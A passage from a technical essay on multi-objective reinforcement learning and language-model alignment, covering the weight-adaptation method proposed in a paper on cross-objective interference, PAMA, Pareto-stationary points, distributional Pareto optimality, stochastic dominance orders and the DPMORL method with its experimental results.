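The last answer is best on everything, but it is too rare to affect the averages much. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is about −0.08, so training initially makes the model less accurate. If every update followed the formula exactly, accuracy would fall from 51% to about 29%, then recover as the best answer came to dominate. Real training works from samples, so the accuracy of a model that rarely produces the best answer may never recover.

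The experiments in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* resemble this example. They trained three small Qwen models, with 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters, to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and compared seven existing ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums, the Tchebycheff rule and PAMA. On some models, all seven improved some objectives at the expense of others. With weighted sums, one model quickly became less accurate as its answers became shorter and clearer. With PAMA, the same model stayed accurate, but at the expense of conciseness and clarity. Qwen3 1.7B was much less prone to the problem. The paper's further analysis suggests that the problem depends on how much probability a model initially gives the best answer, which fits the example, though the proof also needs strong assumptions about the model's gradients.

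The proposed remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, tracks each objective's covariance and raises that objective's weight when the covariance drops below a set level. It gave the most balanced results on all three models, although on two of them its final accuracy was slightly below that of one rival. The method suits a developer who wants every objective to improve. If applied unchanged to a conditioned model, it would interfere with any user's attempt to give up one objective for another, because it would keep raising the weight the user had set low.

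### Pareto-stationary points

Another group of methods looks for updates that improve every objective at once. The standard rule takes the shortest vector that can be made by averaging the gradients with non-negative weights. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), it puts about 0.18 on helpfulness and 0.82 on harmlessness, giving a step of about (0.06, 0.49) that improves both objectives at the same rate of 0.25. Training stops when the shortest average is zero, that is, when weights $c_k\ge0$ that sum to one satisfy

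$$\sum_k c_k\,\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta)=0.$$

Such a point is Pareto-stationary, which means that no small change to the parameters raises every objective at a positive rate. If the objectives are smooth, every Pareto-optimal point in the interior of the parameter space meets this condition, but so do many points that are not Pareto-optimal.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to Pareto-stationary points, which need not be Pareto optimal. They overstate the result by describing these as points where no objective can improve without another getting worse, which is the definition of Pareto optimality. Stationarity concerns only small changes, so a policy can be stationary while a very different policy does better on every objective. A policy is also stationary whenever one objective's gradient is zero, even if the others could still improve, because putting all the weight on that objective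 makes the weighted sum of gradients zero.

Language models can get stuck this way. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1 on every objective, and the model gives it probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. Each objective's gradient is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=-10$, the gradient is about 0.00005, so the model is nearly stationary even though it almost always gives the worse response.

If every objective is concave in the parameters, a stationary point maximises the weighted sum of the objectives with weights $c_k$. It is then Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, and at least weakly Pareto-optimal otherwise. The RLHF objective is concave in the probabilities of responses but generally not in a network's parameters, so stationarity still doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

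PAMA's shortcut may weaken it further. Calculating full gradients for every objective takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters, so He and Maghsudi instead use advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than expected. They set negative advantages to zero and choose the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. If one objective's advantage is zero, that objective gets all the weight, so the combined advantage is zero. If this rule is applied to each response separately, as the formula suggests, the model would learn only from responses that are better than expected on every objective.

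Such a rule can miss improvements that depend on several prompts. Suppose a different answer to one prompt would gain 0.5 in helpfulness and lose 0.1 in harmlessness, while a different answer to another prompt would gain 0.5 in harmlessness and lose 0.1 in helpfulness. Changing both answers would raise the average of each objective across the two prompts by 0.2. But neither new answer is better on both objectives, so a model trained with this rule would learn from neither.

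In He and Maghsudi's own experiment with GPT-2, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on both positive sentiment and length over eight runs. But this was an easy test, because a long text can easily be positive and so the two objectives need not conflict.

The shortest-vector rule also ignores the user's weights. In the example, it puts 0.82 on harmlessness whether the user asked for 0.9 or 0.1, and the point it reaches on the front depends on where training began. MOC addresses this by making the weighted reward one of the two objectives it balances. The conflict-averse gradient method instead searches near the weighted-average gradient for the step that most helps whichever objective gains least. RACO, which aligns language models with conflicting objectives, uses a clipped version of this method. Staying close to the average lets the user's weights influence the result, but local gradients still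 can't rule out a better policy elsewhere.

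## When is a whole distribution of outcomes Pareto-optimal?

The Pareto front is based on average scores, so it can leave out a policy that some users would prefer. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a patient choosing between two treatments. The same numbers can also describe a chatbot whose replies get one score for humour and one for helpfulness. Let A and B now stand for a new pair of policies. Half of A's replies are jokes with no useful content, scoring (1, 0), and the other half are dry but useful answers, scoring (0, 1). Every reply from B is mildly funny and moderately useful, scoring (0.45, 0.45).

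A's average is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B's (0.45, 0.45), so B is not on the front. But suppose a user wants both qualities in the same reply and values a reply at the product of its scores. Every reply from A is worth 0 to this user because one of its scores is always zero, while every reply from B is worth $0.45^2=0.2025$, so this user should get B.

No preference vector leads to B. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the two policies have average weighted scores of

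$$\tfrac12 w+\tfrac12(1-w)=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45\,w+0.45\,(1-w)=0.45,$$

so A wins by 0.05 whatever the weights. The Tchebycheff rule doesn't help either when it works on average scores, because A's averages are closer to the ideal point on both objectives. This is a different problem from a dent in the front. B lies strictly below the front, and any method that looks only at averages will discard it.

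### Averaging before or after the utility function

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the reward vector of a randomly chosen reply and $u$ a utility function. There are two ways to value a policy:

$$\text{SER}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{z}]\big),\qquad\text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{z})\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the reward vectors and then applies the utility function. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages. If the utility is the product of the rewards, A scores 0.25 under SER and 0 under ESR, while B scores 0.2025 under both. SER and ESR are always equal for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the choice between them matters only when the utility function is non-linear.

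*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when only the average over many episodes does. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant. If the regulator caps emissions over a year, SER fits because a clean day can offset a dirty one. If the regulator fines the plant for every day above a limit, ESR fits. Similarly, ESR fits a person who asks a chatbot one question and reads one reply, while SER is a closer fit for an operator who tracks monthly averages.

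Many users are somewhere in between. Suppose a user reads $n$ independent replies and values the batch at the product of its average scores. A's expected value is then

$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big),$$

which is 0 for one reply, 0.2 for five and about 0.208 for six. B is worth 0.2025 for any $n$, so a user who judges replies in batches of six or more should choose A.

ESR can favour a less consistent policy. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries under the utility $z_1^2+z_2^2$. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring makes the rare 10 very valuable.

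Non-linear utilities also depend on the zero point of each reward scale, which is arbitrary in a reward model. If every score in the chatbot example were 3 points higher, each reply from A would be worth $4\times3=12$ and each reply from B $3.45^2\approx11.90$, so the same user would now prefer A. A developer therefore has to fix the scale of each reward before using such a utility.

### Dominance between distributions

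If the developer doesn't know the users' utility functions, it is safe to discard a policy only when some other policy is at least as good for all of them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build their definitions on this idea. The return distribution $\mu(\pi)$ is the joint probability distribution of the reward vectors that policy $\pi$ produces. A distribution $\mu_1$ stochastically dominates a distribution $\mu_2$ if the two differ and

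$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}\sim\mu_1}[f(\mathbf{z})]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}\sim\mu_2}[f(\mathbf{z})]\qquad\text{for every non-decreasing }f.$$

A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no available policy has a return distribution that stochastically dominates its own.

The functions $f$ include step functions, which equal 1 when a reply meets some standard and 0 when it doesn't. The expected value of a step function is the probability of meeting the standard. So if raising a score never makes a reply fail a standard, a policy that dominates another must be at least as likely as the other to meet it. Every reply from B scores at least 0.4 on both objectives and no reply from A does, so A doesn't dominate B. Half of A's replies score at least 0.9 for humour and none of B's do, so B doesn't dominate A. If these are the only two policies available, both are distributionally Pareto-optimal.

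Choosing between A and B at random doesn't change this, although it would remove a dent from an ordinary Pareto front. B always scores at least 0.4 on both objectives, and any policy that sometimes answers as A will sometimes fail to, so no mixture of the two can dominate B.

We can't check the inequality above for every non-decreasing $f$ one by one, but we can state an equivalent condition using couplings. A coupling of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is a joint distribution for a pair $(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})$ in which $\mathbf{X}$ has distribution $\mu_1$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ has distribution $\mu_2$. The inequality holds for every non-decreasing $f$ exactly when some coupling makes $\mathbf{X}$ at least as good as $\mathbf{Y}$ on every objective with probability one. If such a coupling exists, then $f(\mathbf{X})\ge f(\mathbf{Y})$ with probability one and therefore on average. Cai and colleagues take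 the converse from the theory of optimal transport.

When two policies each have the same number of equally likely replies, a coupling can be a one-to-one pairing of those replies. For example, one policy might score (0.9, 0.5) or (0.4, 1) with equal chance, and another (0.3, 0.8) or (0.6, 0.2) with equal chance. If we pair (0.4, 1) with (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.5) with (0.6, 0.2), the first policy's reply is better on both objectives in each pair, so its distribution dominates. If the distributions pool many prompts, paired replies may answer different prompts, so a policy can dominate and still do worse on some prompts.

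Unlike a comparison of averages, stochastic dominance doesn't depend on how a reward scale is stretched. If every score in the chatbot example is replaced by its square root, A's replies still score (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an average of (0.5, 0.5), but B's score about (0.67, 0.67). B now dominates A on average, so the front changes from A to B. The stochastic comparison is unchanged, since a non-decreasing function of the new scores is also a non-decreasing function of the old ones. This invariance is useful for reward models, whose units have no natural meaning, but it doesn't help if the zero point also shifts from prompt to prompt, because pooling then mixes scores that aren't comparable.

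### Why the ordinary front survives

Cai and colleagues prove that every policy on the ordinary Pareto front is also distributionally Pareto-optimal. Suppose that $\pi$ is on the front but that some available policy $\pi'$ stochastically dominates it. Take a coupling in which $\mathbf{X}$ has the distribution of $\pi'$, $\mathbf{Y}$ has the distribution of $\pi$, and $\mathbf{X}$ is never worse than $\mathbf{Y}$ on any objective. Then

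$$\mathbf{J}(\pi')-\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{Y}],$$

and no component of the right-hand side is negative.

At least one component must be positive. Each difference $X_k-Y_k$ is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. If this held for every $k$, then $\mathbf{X}=\mathbf{Y}$ with probability one and the two distributions would be identical, which the definition of dominance rules out. Therefore $\pi'$ Pareto-dominates $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is on the front. The argument needs finite average rewards, which is no real restriction for reward models.

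The converse is false. When only A and B are available, B is distributionally Pareto-optimal even though A has better averages. This is because B is the better of the two for the user who multiplies the scores, and Cai and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest expected utility under a strictly increasing utility function is always distributionally Pareto-optimal.

### Two orders that share a name

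With a single objective, dominance is easier to test using the cumulative distribution function (CDF) $F(v)$, the probability of scoring $v$ or less. One distribution dominates another exactly when its CDF is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one $v$.

Hayes et al. and Röpke et al. extend this test to reward vectors. Their $F(\mathbf{v})$ is the probability that every score is at or below the corresponding entry of $\mathbf{v}$, and they call the resulting relation first-order stochastic dominance. The test is convenient because two distributions with finitely many outcomes only have to be compared at finitely many points. But with two or more objectives, it differs from the relation that Cai et al. use.

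*Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes* (2022) calls the comparison of CDFs the lower orthant order, citing Shaked and Shanthikumar's textbook *Stochastic Orders* (2007) for its definitions. A lower orthant is the set of all vectors at or below a given vector on every objective. Dominance under all non-decreasing functions implies dominance in this order, as *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) points out. An example from the appendix of Röpke and colleagues, with two policies called G and H here, shows that the reverse implication fails.

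| Reward vector | Probability under G | Probability under H |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1/3 |
| (2, 4) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (4, 2) | 1/3 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1/3 |

The CDFs differ only when both entries of $\mathbf{v}$ are at least 2 and below 4. There G's CDF is 0 and H's is 1/3, so G dominates H in the lower orthant order. But a user who multiplies the scores prefers H, which is worth $(4+8+16)/3\approx9.33$ on average, while every outcome of G is worth 8. A user who cares only about the higher of the two scores prefers G, which is worth 4 to them, while H is worth about 3.33 on average. So neither policy dominates the other in Cai and colleagues' sense.

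Each objective taken separately has the same distribution under both policies. The first score is 4 a third of the time, and the second is 4 two thirds of the time. The policies differ in how the scores combine, because H puts its high scores together in the same outcome and therefore its low scores too. Under the lower orthant order, (2, 2) counts against H, but (4, 4) doesn't count in its favor. The upper orthant order, which compares the probabilities of exceeding a given level on every objective, ranks H above G.

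An identity shows which users can rely on the CDF test. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and $M$. Write $\Delta$ for the CDF of $\mathbf{X}$ minus that of $\mathbf{Y}$, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the same difference on each objective alone. Subscripts on $u$ denote partial derivatives. Integrating by parts twice gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{X})]-\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{Y})]=&-\int_0^M u_1(s,M)\,\Delta_1(s)\,ds-\int_0^M u_2(M,t)\,\Delta_2(t)\,dt\\&+\int_0^M\!\!\int_0^M u_{12}(s,t)\,\Delta(s,t)\,ds\,dt.\end{aligned}$$

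If $\mathbf{X}$ passes the CDF test against $\mathbf{Y}$, all three differences are zero or negative. The first line is then never negative, because utility doesn't fall when a score improves. The second line is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if $u_{12}\le0$, the condition Hayes and colleagues impose in their theorem. For G and H, the first line is zero, $\Delta$ is −1/3 on a square of area 4, and the product utility has $u_{12}=1$. The two lines therefore add up to −4/3, which matches 8 minus 9.33.

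The condition $u_{12}\le0$ means that extra helpfulness is worth no more in a funny reply than in a dull one. Röpke and colleagues call such users multivariate risk-averse. A weighted sum satisfies this condition, with $u_{12}=0$. For scores between 0 and 1, so does $1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$, which suits somebody content with either quality. With three objectives, the third mixed derivative must also be nonnegative.

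Users who want both qualities in the same reply don't qualify, although the distributional approach was introduced for them. The product of the scores, which Röpke and colleagues use to motivate their work, has a positive mixed derivative. The minimum of the scores, which they add in a case study, behaves the same way. *Generalized Location-Scale Mixtures of Elliptical Distributions* (2021) describes the upper orthant order through a class of functions that, for two objectives, have a non-negative mixed derivative. That order would therefore suit these users better, but it gives no guarantee to risk-averse users.

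G and H are a counterexample to Hayes and colleagues' claim that if one distribution dominates another in their sense, it gives higher expected utility to everyone with an increasing utility function. Hayes and colleagues also treat two tests as interchangeable, one that compares CDFs and one that compares the probability of Pareto-dominating each vector $\mathbf{v}$. G passes the first test against H but fails the second, because H Pareto-dominates (2, 4) a third of the time and G never does.

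### Sets of undominated policies

Each dominance relation defines a set of policies worth offering to users. Hayes and colleagues' ESR set contains every policy $\pi$ for which no available policy has a CDF that is never higher than $\pi$'s and is lower at some point. They illustrate it with hypothetical vaccines rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. One vaccine averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, and another averages 3.7 and 1.85. Only the first is on the Pareto front. But its safety rating is 1 in a fifth of cases, while the second's safety rating is never below 2, so both are in the ESR set.

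The ESR set can leave out policies on the ordinary front. G and H have the same average scores, so if they are the only policies, both are on the front, yet the CDF test removes H. Röpke and colleagues avoid this by requiring a dominating policy to pass the CDF test and also have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. The policies left undominated form the distributional undominated set. G and H have identical distributions on each objective alone, so neither dominates the other. Röpke and colleagues prove that this set always contains the Pareto front.

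Dominance in Cai and colleagues' sense implies dominance in Röpke and colleagues' sense. By the coupling argument, at least one objective has a strictly higher average, so its distribution must be strictly better. Every policy in the distributional undominated set is therefore distributionally Pareto-optimal, but the reverse need not hold.

All of these definitions compare policies in pairs, and a policy can survive every pairwise comparison without being the best choice for anyone. Röpke and colleagues give an example with three policies. One always scores (1, 5), one always scores (5, 1), and a policy N scores (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal chance. The policy that always scores (1, 5) doesn't dominate N, because N sometimes scores 3 on the first objective. By symmetry, neither does the policy that always scores (5, 1). But for any non-decreasing $u$,

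$$\tfrac12u(1,5)+\tfrac12u(5,1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12u(1,3)+\tfrac12u(3,1).$$

The right-hand side is N's expected utility. The left-hand side is the average of the other two policies' expected utilities, so at least one of them must be at least as good as N. Which one depends on the user, so neither alone dominates N. If $u$ is strictly increasing, the better of the two is strictly better than N.

The convex distributional undominated set removes such policies because it keeps a policy only if no probability-weighted mixture of the available return distributions dominates it. Röpke and colleagues check this with a linear program that searches for mixing proportions that pass the CDF test and improve at least one objective. N fails the check even though its average, (2, 2), is on the Pareto front of the three policies. The convex set can therefore omit policies on the Pareto front, but it contains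 every policy that no mixture beats on average scores.

| Set | What removes a policy from it | Always contains the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|
| ESR set | A rival's CDF is nowhere higher and somewhere lower | No |
| Distributional undominated set | A rival's CDF is nowhere higher, and at least one objective alone is strictly better | Yes |
| Convex distributional undominated set | A mixture of policies meets the condition above | No |
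| Distributionally Pareto-optimal policies | A rival with a different distribution has at least as much expected utility under every non-decreasing function | Yes |

If a language model can represent any distribution over responses, every mixture of policies is also an available policy, so the convex and ordinary undominated sets are the same. N would then fail the pairwise comparison too. If there are also only finitely many prompts and responses, a separating-hyperplane argument like the one for the ordinary front shows that every distributionally Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some strictly increasing utility function. The distinction does matter to a developer who has to choose one model from a fixed list of trained models.

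### How little membership guarantees

The harder it is for one policy to dominate another, the more policies remain undominated. Röpke and colleagues measured how quickly the sets grow by generating random decision problems with two objectives, five of each size. The small problems had 5 states, 2 actions and up to 3 steps, and the large ones had 15 states, 4 actions and up to 7 steps. The table gives the average size of the distributional undominated set and the average share of it that belongs to each smaller set.

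| Problem size | Distributional undominated set | Share in the convex version | Share on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.0 policies | 95.71% | 39.88% |
| Medium | 372.2 policies | 61.27% | 6.28% |
| Large | 639.0 policies | 53.00% | 3.43% |

On the large problems, a user would have hundreds of policies to choose from, compared with perhaps twenty on the Pareto front. Even the convex version of the set keeps more than half of them. The exact counts depend on the algorithm, which merged similar distributions whenever a set grew past a fixed limit, and random problems may have less structure than real ones. Still, the full set grows too large to be practical to present to anyone.

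Some of the extra policies can be better for a user than any policy on the Pareto front. In the case study, the best policy on the front had an expected utility of 34.87 for a user whose utility is the product of the scores, and the best in the larger set had 49.59. For a user whose utility is the minimum score, the figures were 5.37 and 6.49. The same policy was best for both users. This is one example, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the larger set contains the best policy for such users in general, because neither utility meets the condition on the mixed derivative.

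But distributional Pareto-optimality is very weak evidence that a policy is good. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). A dominating policy would have to replace some reply with one that is better on at least one objective and no worse on the other, and no such replacement exists. Every policy for this prompt is therefore distributionally Pareto-optimal, whatever proportions of the three replies it uses. By the same reasoning, a policy for any single prompt is distributionally Pareto-optimal if it only gives replies that no other reply Pareto-dominates.

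Pooling several prompts makes the criterion somewhat more selective. Suppose one prompt allows replies that score (1, 0) or (0, 0.5), and another allows (0, 1) or (0.5, 0). If a policy chooses (0, 0.5) on the first and (0.5, 0) on the second, neither reply is dominated on its own prompt. But switching both replies gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which dominates the original pair once the prompts are pooled.

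The result also depends on which other models are available. A model that always scores (0.9, 0.9) doesn't dominate one that scores (1, 0) once in a thousand replies and (0, 0) otherwise, because a user who values only perfect humour would choose the second model. A third model that scored (1, 0) once in a thousand replies and (0.9, 0.9) otherwise would dominate the second. A developer who compares only a handful of trained models will often find that none dominates another, which is weak evidence in favour of any of them.

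Small differences in spread are enough to prevent dominance. For example, two policies might have normally distributed scores on one objective, the first with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the second with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The first policy doesn't dominate, because the second is more likely to score above any level beyond 110. Scores that high will never occur in practice, since 110 is a hundred standard deviations above the first policy's mean. Two normal distributions with different variances never dominate each other, however far apart their means are. Real reward scores have limits, but a few unusually high scores in a sample can have the same effect.

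In another respect, the criterion is too strict for a language model to meet. A model that samples its responses gives every response some probability, including responses that are worse than another on every objective. Moving that probability to the better response would produce a distribution that dominates the model's. So if any prompt has a dominated response, no such model is exactly distributionally Pareto-optimal among all policies. The optimum for fixed positive weights under a KL penalty is still distributionally Pareto-optimal among policies at least as close to the reference model as it is, because it is on the raw-reward Pareto front of those policies.

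## How do utility functions find distributionally optimal policies?

A developer can find a distributionally Pareto-optimal policy without comparing distributions, by choosing one strictly increasing utility function and finding a policy that maximises its expected value. A utility function is strictly increasing if it rises whenever at least one score rises and none falls. Cai and colleagues prove that a policy found this way is distributionally Pareto-optimal, and Cheng and colleagues rely on the result in UC-MOA.

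### The theorem

Suppose policy $\pi$ maximises the expected value of a strictly increasing $f$, but some available policy $\pi'$ stochastically dominates it. Then there is a coupling in which $\mathbf{X}$ has the return distribution of $\pi'$, $\mathbf{Y}$ has that of $\pi$, and $\mathbf{X}$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{Y}$ on every objective with probability one. The two distributions differ, so $\mathbf{X}\neq\mathbf{Y}$ with positive probability, and whenever they differ, $f(\mathbf{X})>f(\mathbf{Y})$. Therefore

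$$\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{X})]-\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{Y})]=\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{X})-f(\mathbf{Y})]>0,$$

which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ was a maximiser. The argument needs only that the expected utilities are finite.

This can fail if $f$ is only non-decreasing. One example is the minimum of the scores, which economists call a Leontief utility, as Röpke and colleagues note. A policy that always scores (0.5, 0.5) and one that always scores (0.5, 0.9) both have a utility of 0.5. If no other policy does better, both are maximisers, yet the second dominates the first. A constant function is worse, because every policy maximises it. In the version they submitted for review, Cai and colleagues wrongly stated the theorem for any non-decreasing function. The published version requires either that $f$ is strictly increasing or that $\pi$ is the only maximiser. Uniqueness is enough because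 a dominating policy would have at least as much expected utility, and so would also be a maximiser.

To make any non-decreasing utility strict, Cai and colleagues add 0.01 times the mean score:

$$\tilde f(\mathbf{z})=f(\mathbf{z})+\frac{0.01}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k.$$

The two policies above now have utilities of 0.505 and 0.507, so only the second is a maximiser. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the extra term is at most 0.01, and a policy that maximises $\tilde f$ is within 0.01 of the best expected value of $f$.

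But the theorem covers only exact maximisers, and the extra term provides a very weak training signal. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9) is a large gain on the second objective but raises the utility by only 0.002. Ordinary training noise could easily hide a difference of that size, leaving the developer with a dominated policy that is almost optimal for $\tilde f$. The guarantee also does not depend on whether $f$ describes anyone's preferences. If $f$ is zero everywhere, maximising the 0.01 term alone still produces a distributionally Pareto-optimal policy.

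The converse of the theorem can also fail. A policy can be distributionally optimal without maximising expected utility for any utility function, like policy N in the previous section. A search through utility functions would never find such a policy, but users who maximise expected utility lose nothing by missing it.

Cai and colleagues also say that policies optimal for risk-sensitive and safety-constrained objectives are distributionally Pareto-optimal. Their appendix proves a narrower result, for a single objective and two measures of risk. The measures are value at risk, which is the score at a chosen low quantile, and conditional value at risk, which is the average of the scores at or below that quantile. For each measure, at least one policy that does best on it is distributionally Pareto-optimal. Other policies that do equally well may be dominated, since neither measure depends on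 the upper part of the distribution.

### Building a library of utilities

The theorem suggests that we can serve users whose utility functions are unknown by making many different utility functions and training a policy for each. Cai and colleagues call their version of this method Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (DPMORL).

Each utility function is a small neural network with three layers. After every update, training sets any negative weights to zero. Each unit of the hidden layers passes on three versions of its input $x$:

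$$\max(x,-0.5),\qquad\min(x,0.5),\qquad\mathrm{clip}(x,-0.5,0.5),$$

where clip holds $x$ between the two limits. None of the three falls when $x$ rises, and non-negative weights preserve that property from layer to layer, so the output can't fall when a score improves.

Cai and colleagues chose these activations because they made the learned utilities more diverse in practice. Combining them helps because a network with non-negative weights and just the first activation can represent only convex functions, for which each further gain is worth at least as much as the last. That would exclude every user with diminishing returns. The second activation allows diminishing returns, and the third allows a utility that rises steeply around some threshold and is flat on either side.

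A diversity objective then pushes the networks apart. For utility $f_i$ it has one part for values and one for slopes:

$$J_{\text{value}}(f_i)=\min_{j\neq i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\big[f_i(\mathbf{z})-f_j(\mathbf{z})\big]^2,$$

$$J_{\text{slope}}(f_i)=\min_{j\neq i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}'}\left[\frac{f_i(\mathbf{z}')-f_i(\mathbf{z})}{\lVert\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}\rVert}-\frac{f_j(\mathbf{z}')-f_j(\mathbf{z})}{\lVert\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}\rVert}\right]^2.$$

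The points $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are uniform over $[0,1]^K$, and the full objective is $\lambda J_{\text{value}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{slope}}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The minimum compares each function with its nearest neighbour in the library.

The published version of Cai and colleagues' paper says that training minimises this objective, which can't be right, because minimising it would make each function a copy of another. The submitted version has "maximize" in the same sentence, so the published wording is presumably a slip, perhaps because gradient descent maximises a quantity by minimising its negative.

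The slope part is needed because two functions can have very different values and express the same preferences. Even with it, the objective is a rough measure of what users would notice. For two objectives, a few simple pairs give these differences:

| Pair of utilities | Difference in value | Difference in slope | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1/6 | 1 | No, in general |
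| $z_1$ and $z_1+0.5$ | 1/4 | 0 | Yes |
| $z_1$ and $2z_1$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes |

By value alone, $z_1$ is further from its double than from $z_2$. By slope, $z_2$ is further from $z_1$ than the double is, but only twice as far. Scaling up a utility function therefore raises the measured diversity without serving any new user, and the paper doesn't say what fixes the scale of the functions.

Another weakness is that the diversity objective compares utility functions across all of $[0,1]^K$, although returns may fill only a small part of it. DPMORL shifts and rescales returns to fit inside this cube, but it divides every objective's returns by the same number, the widest range of any objective so far. If one objective's returns span 100 points and another's span 1, the second occupies only the strip from 0.495 to 0.505, so the functions in the library differ mostly where no return can fall.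 The submitted paper described a loop that would reduce this problem by regenerating the utility functions to differ on the returns observed during training, but the experiments ran only one round.

### Training a policy on a non-linear utility

Most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the reward it brings now and the value of what follows. The split works because rewards add up, so past rewards don't affect which future is best. With a non-linear utility they do. Write $\mathbf{z}_t$ for the return so far and $\mathbf{G}_t$ for the return still to come. Hayes and colleagues point out that, in general,

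$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{z}_t+\mathbf{G}_t)\big]\;\neq\;u(\mathbf{z}_t)+\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}_t)\big].$$

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards, and its utility is the minimum of its totals on the two objectives. An agent that can condition on the first reward can always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that can condition only on its current state, even if it randomises, picks the wrong reward half the time and finishes with a zero on one objective, so its average utility is 2.

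The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds the return so far to the ordinary state. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) traces the idea to work from 2006. It also describes policy-gradient methods, which can avoid the Bellman equation by simulating whole episodes and applying the utility function to the complete return. The policy still needs the return so far as an input, because no learning algorithm can make up for information the agent lacks when it acts.

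DPMORL uses the augmented state $(s_t,\mathbf{z}_t)$ and pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$R_t=\gamma^{-t}\big[f(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})-f(\mathbf{z}_t)\big],\qquad \mathbf{z}_{t+1}=\mathbf{z}_t+\gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the algorithm adds up the discounted payments, the powers of $\gamma$ cancel and so do all the intermediate utilities:

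$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tR_t=f(\mathbf{z}_{T+1})-f(\mathbf{0}).$$

The last term is a constant, so a policy that maximises the expected sum also maximises expected utility. In Vamplew and Foale's example with no discounting, the agent receives 0 after the first reward because the minimum is still 0. After the second, it receives 4 if the pair is complete and 0 if it isn't. Giving the whole utility at the end would have the same optimum, but the agent would get no feedback before then.

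With this construction, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy, and Cai and colleagues use PPO unchanged. If $f$ is a weighted sum, then $R_t=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}_t$, which doesn't depend on the return so far, and DPMORL becomes ordinary training on weighted rewards.

Each utility function gets its own policy, so training takes a lot of compute. With 20 functions and 10 million steps for each, the main experiments needed 200 million steps per environment. Vamplew and colleagues point to an alternative from earlier work, a single network that takes the utility function's parameters as input and reuses experience gathered under one utility to learn about others.

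### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues first checked that the training step works in a grid world with several goals, each giving random two-dimensional rewards from its own distribution. They wrote utility functions that each favoured a different goal, and each trained policy went to the goal its utility function favoured.

The main comparison used standard environments, including three continuous control tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and MountainCar) and two grid worlds (DeepSeaTreasure and FruitTree). The four rival methods search over weighted sums. One of them, PGMORL, ran only on the control tasks. Each method learned 20 policies.

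Two new measures were meant to capture whole distributions. Constraint satisfaction generates 100 random requirements, each a set of conditions of the form $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}\ge c$. For each requirement it takes the policy most likely to meet it, and then it averages those probabilities. The variance objective generates 100 random sets of weights and, for each set, takes the policy with the highest value of

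$$\sum_k a_k\,\mathbb{E}[z_k]-\sum_k b_k\,\mathrm{sd}(z_k),$$

where the non-negative weights $a_k$ and $b_k$ together sum to one and sd is the standard deviation. Higher is better on both measures.

| Environment | Constraints, DPMORL | Constraints, best rival | Variance objective, DPMORL | Variance objective, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1645.89 | 979.74 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.82 | 0.64 | 431.26 | 83.49 |
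| MountainCar | 1.00 | 1.00 | −16.32 | −22.73 |
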